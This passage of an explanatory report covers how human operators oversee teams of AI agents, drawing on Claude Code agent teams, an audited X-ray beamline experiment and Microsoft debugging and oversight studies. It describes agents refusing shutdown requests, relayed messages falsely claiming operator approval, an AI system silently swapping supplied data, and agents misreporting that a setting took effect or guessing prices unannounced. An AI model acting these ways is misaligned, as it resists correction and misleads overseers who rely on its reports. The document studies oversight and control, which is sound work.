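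Each agent has a mailbox, a file on the operator's computer. Claude Code reports a message as sent once it has written the text to the recipient's file, so a message reported as sent may still be unread. If the writing fails, for example because the disk is full, the sender gets an error.

### Two routes for one order

Suppose the shop's team runs in Claude Code and the operator wants the coder to leave the customer table alone until the audit. The operator can type this into the main session. The lead then decides whether to tell the coder. If it does, it writes a message in its own words and sends it to the coder's mailbox, and Claude Code delivers it automatically. The operator can open the coder's transcript to check what the lead passed on.

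The message may still arrive too late. Anthropic explains that a busy agent reads messages from other sessions between tool calls, so a database command that had already started would finish before the agent saw the message. On 3 November, Anthropic (2026) changed this for agents working in the background, so the software now moves the running command aside to deliver the message sooner but doesn't stop the command.

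The operator can also message the coder directly. To do this, the operator selects the coder with the arrow keys in a panel below the prompt, presses Enter to open its transcript, and types. With a different display setting, each teammate has its own pane, and the operator clicks into the coder's. The coder gets the operator's exact words, so the lead can't soften or omit them.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the lead is told about a direct message. The lead could get the information indirectly, because the software sends it each teammate's final answer when that teammate finishes. If the coder ends with "I left the customer table alone because of the audit", the lead has both the rule and the reason for it. If the coder ends with "done", the lead may have neither. The operator therefore can't rely on a direct message staying confidential, or on the lead taking it into account. An operator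 who wants the lead to plan around the order should send it to the lead too.

In Claude Code, ordinary text typed in a teammate's transcript goes to that teammate, but built-in commands go to the lead's session. An operator who tries to clear the coder's conversation from there would clear the lead's instead. Claude Code asks for confirmation before it runs the clear command from this view.

### How often a lead writes back

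Sending orders through the lead works only if the lead messages its workers, and Samway and colleagues' study of coding teams suggests that leads rarely do. When the whole team had the messaging tool and ran on Sol, the strongest of three GPT-5.6 models, workers sent the lead 14.2 messages per task and the lead sent 2.0 to the workers. When the whole team ran on Luna, the weakest, the figures were 10.4 and 0.2. No human gave orders during these tasks, so the leads had less to pass on than they would in a supervised team.

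Samway and colleagues also counted how often the lead answered a worker's question. The table covers teams whose lead had instructions to use workers for planning, writing and checking the program. The last column compares each team with the same team without the messaging tool, and gives 95% intervals.

| Lead | Workers | Questions answered | Workers' messages rejected | Change in score (points) |
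|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Sol | 74% | 1% | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Sol | Luna | 16% | 55% | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| Terra | Terra | 28% | 0% | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
| Terra | Luna | 20% | 50% | −3.5 ± 1.5 |
| Luna | Luna | 9% | 50% | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

The 74% depends on more than the lead, since the same model answered only 16% of questions when its workers ran on Luna. The count is also strict, including an answer only if the lead wrote to the worker before the worker sent anything else. Many of the questions were easy. Workers most often asked where to find the original program after overwriting their copy, and the lead told them where a spare was. A question about what the operator meant would be harder for a lead to answer.

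About half of Luna's messages never reached anyone, typically because the model had put the recipient under the wrong label in the tool call or had written to an agent that didn't exist, such as "agent_lead". An operator who watched only the lead would not have known that a worker had tried to ask something. The failed messages may have contributed to Luna's lower scores, but the experiment doesn't separate them from other effects of messaging. The Sol team's score didn't improve either, even though almost every message arrived. Samway and colleagues attribute this to the content of the messages, which were mostly progress reports to a lead that would receive each worker's result anyway.

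Telling the Sol workers to treat other agents as collaborators raised messages between workers only from 0.7 to 1.0 per task, so an operator who gives a rule to one worker shouldn't expect that worker to pass it on to the others.

### From broadcasts to separate messages

Agents in Claude Code could once send a single message to the whole team. Earlier in 2026, alexop.dev listed a broadcast to all teammates among the program's message types. According to zhanghandong's analysis of the code, an agent addressed the message to an asterisk, and the software copied it into every other member's mailbox, then returned the list of recipients. By autumn, Anthropic's instructions for reaching everyone were to send each recipient a separate message.

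Anthropic's page on agent teams doesn't explain the change. One possible motive is cost, since the guide claude-howto had advised using broadcasts sparingly because their cost grows with the team. But separate messages to everyone cost just as much to read and more to write, so the change would save money only if agents now write to fewer teammates.

The old broadcast also sent separate copies, so the practical loss is small. But all the copies had the same text, and one list showed who had been sent it. A lead that writes five messages can word them differently or forget one, and a recipient can't tell from its own copy whether the others received the same rule.

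Every message the operator sends to a teammate is now a private command, in the sense used for the shop. To reach the whole team, the operator can ask the lead to write to each teammate or paste the order into each transcript. The operator can also put rules known in advance in CLAUDE.md, which gives every agent the same text. Teammates load this file when they start, so it is a poor way to give an urgent order to a team that is already running.

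### Stopping a teammate

Some of the operator's controls depend on the teammate's cooperation, and others don't.

| What the operator does | What happens | Can the teammate refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the lead to shut the teammate down | The lead sends a request, and the teammate exits or explains why it won't | Yes |
| Types "stop" in the teammate's transcript | The teammate reads it as an instruction | Yes, and it may misunderstand |
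| Presses Escape while viewing the transcript | Claude Code interrupts the teammate's current turn | No |
| Selects the teammate and presses x | Claude Code stops the teammate | No |
| Denies a permission request | Claude Code doesn't carry out the action | No |

A teammate may be right to refuse a shutdown if it is halfway through changing several files, and it can explain to the operator what stopping would leave broken. Even a teammate that agrees to shut down first finishes its current request or tool call, which Anthropic warns can take time. The operator should therefore use the keys to stop an agent that is doing damage.

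However, pressing x may not keep a teammate stopped. In the default display, when the lead messages a teammate that is no longer running, Claude Code restarts it with its saved conversation and gives it the message as its next prompt. Anthropic makes no exception for teammates that the operator stopped. A lead that hasn't been told why the coder stopped could restart it by asking for a progress report, so the operator should tell the lead not to message it.

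The operator can also set enforced rules in advance with hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at fixed points. Hooks can run when an agent creates a task, when an agent marks a task complete, and when a teammate is about to go idle. If the script returns a particular exit code, the software blocks the step and sends feedback to the agent. A team could use this to stop an agent from marking a task complete before the tests pass.

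### Permission prompts and automatic plan approval

When a teammate needs permission for an action, the prompt appears in the lead's session. The operator has to answer it there, because no agent can approve it. This keeps the whole team's requests in one place, but five busy teammates can produce a lot of them. Anthropic suggests approving common operations in advance to reduce the interruptions, though the operator then no longer sees those operations before they happen. On 6 November, Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code deny any action that would have needed a prompt, so the agent carries on without the action instead of waiting for an answer.

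Teammates normally start with the same permission mode as the lead. If the operator has told the lead to skip permission checks, every teammate skips them too. The operator can change an individual teammate's mode only after it starts, so a risky teammate may begin work before anyone has restricted it.

Despite its name, plan approval involves no review by the lead or the operator, which makes it different from permission prompts. If the lead is in plan mode when it starts a teammate, the teammate can only read files until it has prepared a plan. It then sends the lead a request for approval, which Claude Code grants as soon as it arrives. Anthropic calls this "the designed exception" to the rule that the operator answers prompts. It doesn't give a reason, but it points out that the teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. The designers may have thought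 that checking the actions was enough.

In February, when the feature was new, Osmani (2026) wrote in *Claude Code Swarms* that the lead could reject a plan and the teammate would revise and resubmit it. The operator could also give the lead criteria, such as approving only plans that included tests. Following that advice today still makes the teammate plan first, which may improve its work, but the criteria have no effect because the lead never considers the plan before it is approved. A log of the exchange would show a request followed by an approval, so an investigator could easily conclude that the lead had reviewed the plan and found it sound.

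The permission checks don't fully replace the missing review, because each prompt shows only one action, and each edit in a bad redesign of the login system can look reasonable by itself. If the team skips permission checks, nobody reviews the plan or the edits. If the operator has approved file edits in advance, a teammate can go from plan to finished change without asking for permission.

alexop.dev recommends that operators correct a plan written by a single session before asking for teammates to carry it out. It estimates that a plan takes about 10,000 tokens, while a team that heads in the wrong direction uses more than 500,000.

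### Relayed messages and the operator's consent

One agent could claim the operator's authority in a message to another. The coder might write to the tester, "The operator has approved deleting the old backups." The claim could be true, mistaken or made up, and the tester has no way to tell which.

Claude Code deals with this by telling the receiving agent that the message came from another Claude session and not from the operator. The message can still direct the agent's work, but it can't answer a permission prompt or stand in for the operator's consent. If deleting the backups needs permission, the operator still gets a prompt. Anthropic also rules out getting round a refusal by asking another teammate to do the denied action.

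These rules are fairly recent. Anthropic (2026) announced in its release notes for 8–12 June that messages relayed from other sessions "no longer carry user authority", which implies that they previously did.

The label only informs the agent, which might ignore it. The permission prompt is enforced, but only for actions that need permission. If the tester's settings already allow it to delete files, nothing forces it to check the coder's claim. In auto mode, a classifier judges actions so that the operator sees fewer prompts. The classifier also reviews each message between agents, can block it before delivery, and treats any relayed claim of approval as untrusted.

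Even if the operator did approve the deletion and asked the lead to pass that on, the approval reaches the tester in the same form as an invented one. The operator can therefore send instructions through the lead but has to give consent directly to the tester. Orders sent through the lead and orders sent directly differ in authority as well as in who sees them.

Sessions that belong to the same operator but not to the same team follow the same rules, with some extra screening. A session that bypasses permission prompts holds each incoming message until the operator approves it, unless the sender identifies itself as bypassing them too. Claude Code drops the message if nobody answers within the time limit, which is five minutes by default. This screening makes sense because no later prompt would catch a bad request, but two such sessions can still message each other without approval. According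 to Anthropic, the agent reads the whole of a delivered message, while the operator sees only the sender's name and the first line unless they expand it. An operator who glances at the screen can therefore miss an instruction in the second line.

In August, Anthropic extended these messages to sessions on the operator's other computers. Ishikawa (2026) tried out the feature in *Claude Code v2.1.225~v2.1.226 Major Updates*. The operator can require approval before any message leaves the machine, even when the session skips ordinary permission prompts.

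### What remains when the session ends

When the lead's session ends, Claude Code deletes the team's directory, which contains the list of members and, judging by where Anthropic places the files, the mailboxes. The task list stays on the operator's computer as long as the session transcripts do, a period the operator can set. This is an improvement on the feature's first months, when the cleanup that alexop.dev describes also removed the task files.

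An investigator can therefore see which tasks the team had and how far each one got, but must piece the commands together from the transcripts. An order that went through the lead should appear in two transcripts, first in the operator's words and then in the lead's. If the two versions differ, the lead changed the order. A direct order should appear only in the teammate's transcript. Someone who reads only the lead's transcript would see the coder change course for no apparent reason and might blame the coder for the operator's decision.

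The investigator also can't ask the coder later, because resuming a session doesn't restore teammates that ran in the default display. The resumed lead may try to message teammates that no longer exist. The transcripts are then the main evidence, and they last only until the retention period ends. That may be long enough to trace a programming bug, but scientists, including the team that built agents for an X-ray beamline on this software, may have to explain a result long afterwards.

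## Tracing decisions and errors at an X-ray beamline

A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and a beamline is one of the stations around it where scientists put samples in the beam. Beamline time is scarce and a measurement can permanently change the sample, so a team with a strange result often can't repeat the experiment and has to work out what happened from its records.

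*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) draws on complete transcripts of three sessions at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, in which one scientist directed a team of agents running in Claude Code for more than 50 hours in total. The researchers used the transcripts to reconstruct who had proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each step and on what evidence, a record they call decision provenance.

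The researchers counted the messages between each pair of participants in the third session but did not compare channels, so the study does not show whether orders worked better when sent straight to a specialist agent or through the lead. It does show how much an investigator can reconstruct when every channel leaves a record.

### One scientist and five agents

The main sample was a film of semiconductor nanorods. In some places the rods lay flat in layers, and in others they stood upright in a hexagonal pattern. The team had to find these regions and the boundaries between them. The scientist changed the goal as results came in.

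A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four specialists:

- the instrument agent, which controls the beamline (the study calls it the Operator-cog, but it is not the human operator);
- the analysis agent, which turns each scattering pattern into numbers such as the height of a peak;
- the sampling agent, which sets up a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the unmeasured parts of the map and how uncertain each prediction is, to choose where to measure next;
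- the writing agent, which produces live plots and reports.

The lead was the scientist's main point of contact. The scientist could also write directly to any specialist, for example to inspect its code or ask for a small change.

Three ordinary programs run the measurement loop by writing short text files for each other, without relying on messages between agents. The sampling program writes down the next position, the instrument program moves the sample there and records an image, the analysis program extracts the numbers, and the sampling program updates its model. The agents write and edit these programs, so an order to change the experiment affects measurements only after it becomes a change in code or settings.

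A separate program, the bridge, connects the instrument agent to the beamline's control software. The scientist can close the bridge at any time, which immediately disconnects the agents from the beamline. This control is enforced but covers only the instrument, so the agents could presumably keep editing code and analysing old data. The scientist could also interrupt the motors by hand, and the motors' usual travel limits remained the main protection against unsafe movement. The instrument agent was very cautious and asked permission even to alter a sample's name slightly.

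### From transcripts to decisions

The three sessions produced 4,794 messages. The audit used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to process them in five steps.

1. **Label the messages.** Two raters, which were the same model with differently worded prompts, gave each message a main intent: idea, decision, finding, error correction, question, status or other. They did not see who had sent it, so they couldn't label a message a decision just because the scientist wrote it. A third rater settled disagreements.
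2. **Extract the events.** One message can contain several contributions. In the third session, the lead wrote only 42 messages whose main purpose was to propose an idea, but it proposed 283 ideas. Two separate passes listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in each relevant message. The audit kept whatever both passes found, and anything that only one found needed the support of two out of three verifiers. This left 4,841 events.
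3. **Link them.** A decision can take up an earlier idea or rely on a finding or correction. A correction points back to the wrong claim and to the message where someone first caught the problem, and forward to the message reporting the fix. A link counts only if two of three verifiers accept it.
4. **Find the outcome.** The audit searches forward from each idea to see whether someone adopted, deferred or declined it, and whether anyone later reversed that choice.
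5. **Connect decisions to code.** The transcripts contain the old and new text of every edit made with the agents' editing tools, along with its time and author. The audit joins decisions to the edits that carried them out, and edits to the findings they produced.

The last step shows more than the command record in the simulated town, where an operator could see only that residents had gathered at the library after an order. At the beamline, an investigator can often name the lines of code through which a decision took effect. This still doesn't prove that the decision caused the result. The audit picks out candidate findings that share content with an edit, including any from the 20 minutes after it, and verifiers then judge whether the connection is real, but nobody reran the experiment without the edit.

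### Who decided

The ranges below run over the three sessions.

| Share of | Human | Lead | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 16–19% | 67–72% | 11–17% |
| Tokens | under 1% | 74–86% | 14–25% |
| Ideas | 20–21% | 49–57% | 22–31% |
| Decisions | 31–38% | 53–58% | 8–11% |
| Findings | 2–3% | 44–59% | 38–54% |
| Errors introduced | 5–6% | 45–61% | 28–40% |
| Errors caught | 9–20% | 41–48% | 33–51% |

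The scientist typed roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tokens in each session, while the agents produced around two million, yet the scientist made about a third of the decisions. Many were decisions on the agents' proposals. When someone other than the proposer decided on an idea, it was the scientist in 51–55% of cases and the lead in 35–44%.

Every decision counts equally in these shares, whether it changed the aim of the experiment or approved a minor setting. The audit counts an instruction that introduces a new action as both an idea and a decision. Such instructions make up 30–37% of the scientist's decisions and 25–30% of the lead's. The team adopted 77–82% of the scientist's ideas, compared with 64–66% of the lead's, but the gap could reflect the scientist's authority as much as the quality of the ideas.

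The agents usually started quickly. The audit could link 226 of the scientist's decisions to an edit, and the median time from decision to first edit was three to four minutes. Changes to the running experiment took longer to have an effect. The scientist requested 23 of these, such as a new goal or search region, and the median time from the request to the first measurement under the new settings was 22 minutes. The three session medians were 15, 22 and 53 minutes. Measured from the scientist's final approval, the overall median was 12 minutes.

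The changes in the third session were more ambitious. In one, which took 47 minutes, the agents made the experiment follow the orientation of two structures at once. Luthra and colleagues say that modifications at this beamline used to take a few hours each, but they did not run the same changes without agents, so it is uncertain how much time the agents saved. The bridge matters because even 22 minutes is far too long in an emergency.

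### Who made the errors and who caught them

The audit found 392 corrections and identified who had introduced the error in 356 of them. The table adds up the three sessions.

| Error introduced by | Errors | Caught by the introducer | Caught by the human | Caught by the lead | Caught by another specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 2 | – | 14 | 5 |
| Lead | 190 | 88 | 27 | – | 75 |
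| Specialists | 145 | 39 | 26 | 66 | 14 |

The lead introduced more errors than anyone else, but it also wrote most of the messages. It introduced about six errors per 100 messages, compared with two or three for the scientist and between 15 and 33 for the specialists. Per token, the scientist would have by far the highest error rate, because the scientist wrote so little. The shares of errors therefore show where an investigator will find most of them, but not which participant is least reliable. They also leave out any error that nobody noticed.

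In 59–68% of corrections, two or more participants took part in introducing, catching or fixing the error. They didn't necessarily share the blame. If the lead misreads a result and the analysis agent points this out, two participants are involved but only one made the mistake. A single participant introduced, caught and fixed the error in 7–13% of corrections. In 32–41% of corrections, nothing needed fixing because the error was in a statement, not in the code or settings.

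In the second session, the lead had a context window of 200,000 tokens instead of a million, and the software compacted its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. Specialists caught 59% of the lead's errors in that session, but only 30% in the first and 25% in the third. Many of their corrections concerned the lead's claims about the specialists' own programs. Luthra and colleagues think the smaller window may explain this. If they are right, an operator who wants to know what a specialist's program is doing should ask that specialist rather than the lead, particularly late in a long job.

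The scientist's errors were mostly slips. The scientist gave the wrong data folder, and the lead corrected it. The scientist's value for q, the quantity that locates a peak in the scattering pattern, was off by a factor of ten. The lead spotted this error and the analysis agent confirmed it. The analysis agent also used a calibration measurement to show that the scientist's nominal distance between sample and detector was inaccurate. In the third session, the scientist said the team had collected no data yet, but the lead found the files on disk.

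In all these cases, the agents could check the scientist's statement against a file, a calculation or a calibration. They would have had nothing similar to check against if the scientist had chosen the wrong scientific question.

The agents tended to find problems by reading code and logs, while the scientist noticed when the output made no physical sense, often by looking at the writing agent's plots. The scientist caught that the measurements had shifted towards the hexagonal regions when the team wanted the layered ones, and the lead and the sampling agent traced this to a bias in how the program chose positions. The scientist also caught that the analysis had assigned orientations to patterns with no valid peak.

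### A setting that had no effect

One correction from the third session shows how the parts of a record are connected. The sampling program's minimum step affects how closely it can space its measurements. The lead confirmed the configured value of 0.01 mm.

The loop kept running, and the writing agent plotted the measured positions. The scientist noticed that the plotted points still lay on a grid with a spacing of 0.05 mm, which would not have happened if the program had been using the new minimum. After the scientist pointed this out, the sampling agent found that the code was not applying the setting properly and corrected it.

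The lead had confirmed that the setting had the right value but had not checked whether the program's behaviour had changed. The staff notice in the simulated town was also accepted without evidence of whether it took effect, but at the beamline that evidence existed in the positions of the measurements. The beam was 0.1 to 0.2 mm wide, so neighbouring measurements overlapped even on the coarser grid and the fault probably did little harm. Failing to apply a limit on where a motor may travel could do much more.

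Assigning responsibility for the error is harder than reconstructing what happened. The lead made the false claim, but the fault was in the sampling code, which the lead may not have written. An investigator who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know about both the claim and the fault, because a better check by the lead would have exposed the fault but not fixed it. The lesson for operators is to ask for evidence that the setting took effect, such as the next ten positions, rather than confirmation of the setting.

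Until the scientist spoke up, the transcripts alone would have been misleading, because the last statement in them about the minimum step was that it was correct. For this reason, *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that a log of prompts, tool calls and times is necessary but not sufficient, and that auditors also need to know which files and results support each claim.

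### How far the audit can be trusted

Luthra and colleagues tested the audit by having people and other models repeat parts of it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people who labelled the same 60 messages agreed on 57% of them, compared with about 19% expected by chance, so κ = (0.57 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or 0.47, which researchers conventionally call moderate. The sample deliberately included 17 hard cases.

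The audit's labels agreed with those two people about as well as the two people agreed with each other, with values of 0.44 and 0.48. The audit's own two raters agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.86 or more, but they were copies of one model and could share the same mistakes. The human raters may not have been independent either, since the study identifies them as ET and GL, which match the initials of two of its authors.

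The audit classed 61–67% of messages as involving interpretation or judgment, but this label is less reliable than some others. The human raters agreed only weakly on which messages it fits (κ of 0.22 to 0.38). They tended to apply it only when interpretation made up most of the message, whereas the models applied it whenever a message contained any.

The chains matter most for tracing errors. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, checked whole chains and rejected any with even one wrong link or wrongly credited participant. They confirmed 79–94% of the chains, depending on the model and chain type. A human rater confirmed 62–86%.

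The human figures come from small samples. The lowest is eight out of 13 randomly chosen decision chains, which is compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 86%. The human rater agreed with each OpenAI model on only seven of those 13 chains. The rater confirmed 18 of 21 correction chains, which is more encouraging for anyone investigating errors.

The overall pattern holds under stricter counting. Counting only the chains that both OpenAI models confirmed changes the share of corrections involving several participants from 59–68% to 58–70%, and the share of decisions that drew on someone else's input from 42–52% to 37–46%. A single chain is much less reliable, since about one in five may contain a wrong link. An investigator can use the chains to find the relevant messages, but should read those messages before blaming anyone.

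There are no known correct answers to check the audit against. *AgentTrails* (2026), which reconstructs how the steps in an agent's log depend on each other, lists the same problem as an open question. Agreement between raters shows only that they apply the definitions in similar ways, and the audit may still have the wrong cause. The results also come from one scientist at one beamline on one agent platform. A scientist who trusted the lead more, or who often bypassed it, might have produced very different shares.

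### What is lost without the messages

An instrument's own files are a poor substitute for transcripts. Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FAIR Data*, analysed about 118,000 events that an atomic force microscope had saved over more than three years. From the files alone they could reconstruct sessions, likely changes of probe and typical sequences of measurements. In the sessions they took to be run by hand, 31.8% of measuring time went on retries, in which someone measured the same area again with different settings. The files show which settings changed, but not what was wrong with the previous image or whether a person, a script or an agent was in control.

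Kalinin and colleagues propose that, for each decision an AI system makes, instruments should record the goal, the evidence, the options considered, the chosen action and any human override. They don't want people to have to describe every adjustment. Operators who give written orders avoid most of that work because their messages already contain many of the decisions and some of the reasons.

Evidence from computational research also supports keeping the full record. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had a language model look for methodological flaws in research that AI systems had carried out. It judged correctly 51% of the time, close to chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. In one run, a system had replaced the supplied data with data of its own. The log recorded the reason, faster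 prototyping, but the paper didn't mention the switch.

At the beamline, messages the scientist sent directly to specialists would be most at risk, because the lead's transcript should not contain them.

Suppose the scientist had reported the 0.05 mm grid directly to the sampling agent, and nobody had kept that agent's transcript. The sampling agent would then tell the lead that it had repaired the minimum step. An auditor who read the lead's confirmation followed by the sampling agent's repair would conclude that the sampling agent caught the error, because the record wouldn't show that the scientist had looked at the plot.

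The audit's rules would produce this mistake. When several messages repeat a contribution, the audit credits the first one, so if that message is missing, the credit moves to the earliest surviving repetition. Blame moves the same way. If the scientist had privately given the analysis agent the wrong q value, the bad results would look like the agent's error. The scientist wrote fewer than 300 messages in each session, so losing even a few dozen could noticeably distort the human share of decisions and errors.

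An auditor might not realise that part of a transcript was missing, because a few more untraceable errors and decisions would look normal. Even with complete transcripts, the audit could not link 10–15% of decisions to any earlier idea or evidence, and for 36 of the 392 corrections it found no message that introduced the error.

Researchers have to plan to keep their transcripts, because Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default and lets users turn them off altogether. According to Anthropic's page on data use, Claude Code stores transcripts so that users can resume a session. The beamline sessions were weeks apart, so a team that kept the default could lose the first session's transcripts before it finished the last session.

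A team has good reasons to be careful with the transcripts it keeps. Claude Code stores them unencrypted, and they include any password that appears in a command's output. An audit also exposes the messages to more readers, in this case models from two companies and at least two human raters. Luthra and colleagues published only a sanitised excerpt of the audit data from one session and offer the rest on request, subject to the facility's security policy. Limiting access like this is a better way to protect confidential orders than deleting them, because an investigator with permission can still find out who gave them.

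## Can people find the faulty step? Two Microsoft studies

Nobody at the beamline reran an experiment to test a suspected cause, but when a team of agents works entirely in software, researchers can often rerun the job from the step they suspect and see whether the outcome changes. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built for this, AGDebugger, and a study that observed 14 people using it.

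The researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, began by interviewing five Microsoft developers who had built agent teams. A team might exchange 50 to 100 messages or more on one task. The developers saved them all to one text file and read it afterwards. To test a fix, they had to restart the task from the beginning, and the error might not recur.

### Editing a message and rerunning

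The studies used a five-agent team called Magentic-One. A lead plans the work, and the other four write code, run it, read files and browse the web. A central program queues every message and delivers them in the order they arrived. With the AGDebugger tool, the user can let the queue run, pause it, or release one message at a time. The user can also broadcast a message to all the agents or send a private one to any of them.

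Before the team processes each message, AGDebugger saves a checkpoint of every agent's state. For the web agent, this includes the address of the page and the position on it. If the user edits an old message, the tool restores the agents to the checkpoint before that message, puts the edited version in the queue and lets the team continue. This creates a fork, a new session that shares its earlier messages with the original run. The tool keeps both and shows them side by side.

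In one task, the team had to find the Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 baseball season and report how many at-bats he had. The lead gave the web agent a general instruction, and the web agent misread the table of statistics. Judging from the log, the cause could be either a vague instruction or a web agent that is bad at reading tables. The user can separate these explanations by changing the instruction to "sort the table by walks and report the first row" and rerunning the task from that message. If the team then gets the right answer, the difference must come from the edit or from chance, because everything before that message is the same in both runs.

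The web agent receives the edited text as an ordinary message from the lead. This works for testing what would have happened if the lead had written something else. In a working team, an investigator couldn't tell that a person gave the order without also seeing the fork.

### Fourteen people and two failing runs

Six people first tried to explain why the team had failed at two tasks. The logs contained 71 and 90 messages, or roughly 6,400 and 7,200 words. Each person had 15 minutes per run, and examined one with the full tool and the other with a version that could not edit messages or compare sessions. With the full tool, they read for about 10 minutes before they tried an edit. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but they described the errors equally well with either version.

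Eight other people then had 30 minutes to steer one of the failed runs to the right answer. Epperson and colleagues gave them a list of the errors that the first group had found, but only two of the eight succeeded.

The eight participants made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. The two people who succeeded both edited a message near the start of the run. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other had them sort the table first. Two successes are too few to show that early edits work better, but it is plausible that they do, because late in a run an agent's context is full of older messages, and the model may give those more weight than the edited one.

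Some edits failed because the user didn't know how the agents worked. The web agent could do only one thing per instruction, so a sensible request to visit three websites failed. A supervisor can therefore identify the right step and still give an order the agent can't carry out. The studies did not compare messages to the whole team with messages to one agent, so they don't show which channel works better for corrections.

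### When a rerun misleads

Language models don't always give the same answer to the same input, so a rerun may succeed by luck. Epperson and colleagues found that participants were often unsure whether an edit had made any difference.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often agents succeed on a retry by luck. They gave single agents office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries, and kept 62 runs from agents that had failed the same task repeatedly. They restored each run to a random step, had the agent repeat its original action and let it continue. About 28% of these continuations succeeded, although nobody had corrected anything. A user who makes one edit and sees one success could easily credit the edit wrongly.

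Canale and Soulis therefore compare each correction with a placebo. They restore the run to the chosen step and continue it five times with the corrected action and five times with the original one. The score, which they call causal repair, is

causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

In one run of 44 steps, the agent failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Most of the 13 language models that diagnosed the run chose step 43, where the agent sent the email, and rewrote it. With most of these rewrites, all five continuations of the run succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. This difference is a causal repair of 80 points. Another model changed the refund at step 42 instead, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five when the agent repeated the original refund. Five continuations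 are a small sample, but the example suggests that changing the step next to the faulty one can be worse than changing nothing.

A high score shows that a correction works, but not where the trouble began, because a late correction can rescue a run from a mistake that another agent made much earlier. That may not matter to an operator who wants to get the job done, but it matters to an investigator who wants to know who was at fault.

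A rerun's reliability also depends on how fully its checkpoint restores the original state. AGDebugger restores the page a web agent was visiting, but not the state of the scripts on the page or of the remote site. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's history for its behaviour should test that claim from a restored state, and should measure how accurately the state was restored. They found no such measurement in several existing methods. Canale and Soulis could check that every earlier observation was reproduced exactly, because their shop was a simulation.

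Some actions can't be undone. If the agent has sent an email, restoring its state doesn't recall the message, and the rerun may send another. If the tester in the shop's team has added a column to the customer table, resetting the tester leaves the column in place. Operators can test a suspected cause on a copy of the database, but in the real one they need a control that stops the agent before it takes an irreversible action.

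Software can also choose the edits. *DoVer* (2025) forms a hypothesis about why a team failed, then tests it by changing a message and rerunning the job. It recovered 18–28% of Magentic-One's failed trials on two sets of tasks, and 49% of another agent team's failures on maths problems. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the model generate the suspected step again, without needing a correction, and measures how much the outcomes change.

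### Faster checks, the same missed errors

AGDebugger's users knew that the run had failed, but supervisors usually have to decide whether anything is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface to an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The interface shows the agent's plan, each action, summaries and screenshots.

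The research had three stages with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first stage, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, person and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium in ten of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

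The second stage tested three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification", which combined a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each format had its own tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

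The participants' reasons help explain the low figure for the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited a sensible website, but not that it read the wrong row there.

For the third stage, the researchers combined the specification with the full record of the run. Ticks, question marks and crosses showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and links led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser. The table combines the published results with counts calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

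| Measure | Original | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants rejected fewer right answers. They accepted the same number of wrong answers as before, and with more confidence. The sample was small, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

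The checklist may have misled people. The researchers wrote it by hand but based it on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think such ticks might have added to the false confidence. A checklist would be better evidence if its ticks depended on something other than the agent's account, such as a calculation or the source website.

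Participants could also repeat the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use, so people at work may miss more errors than these participants did.

### Correcting the plan before the agents act

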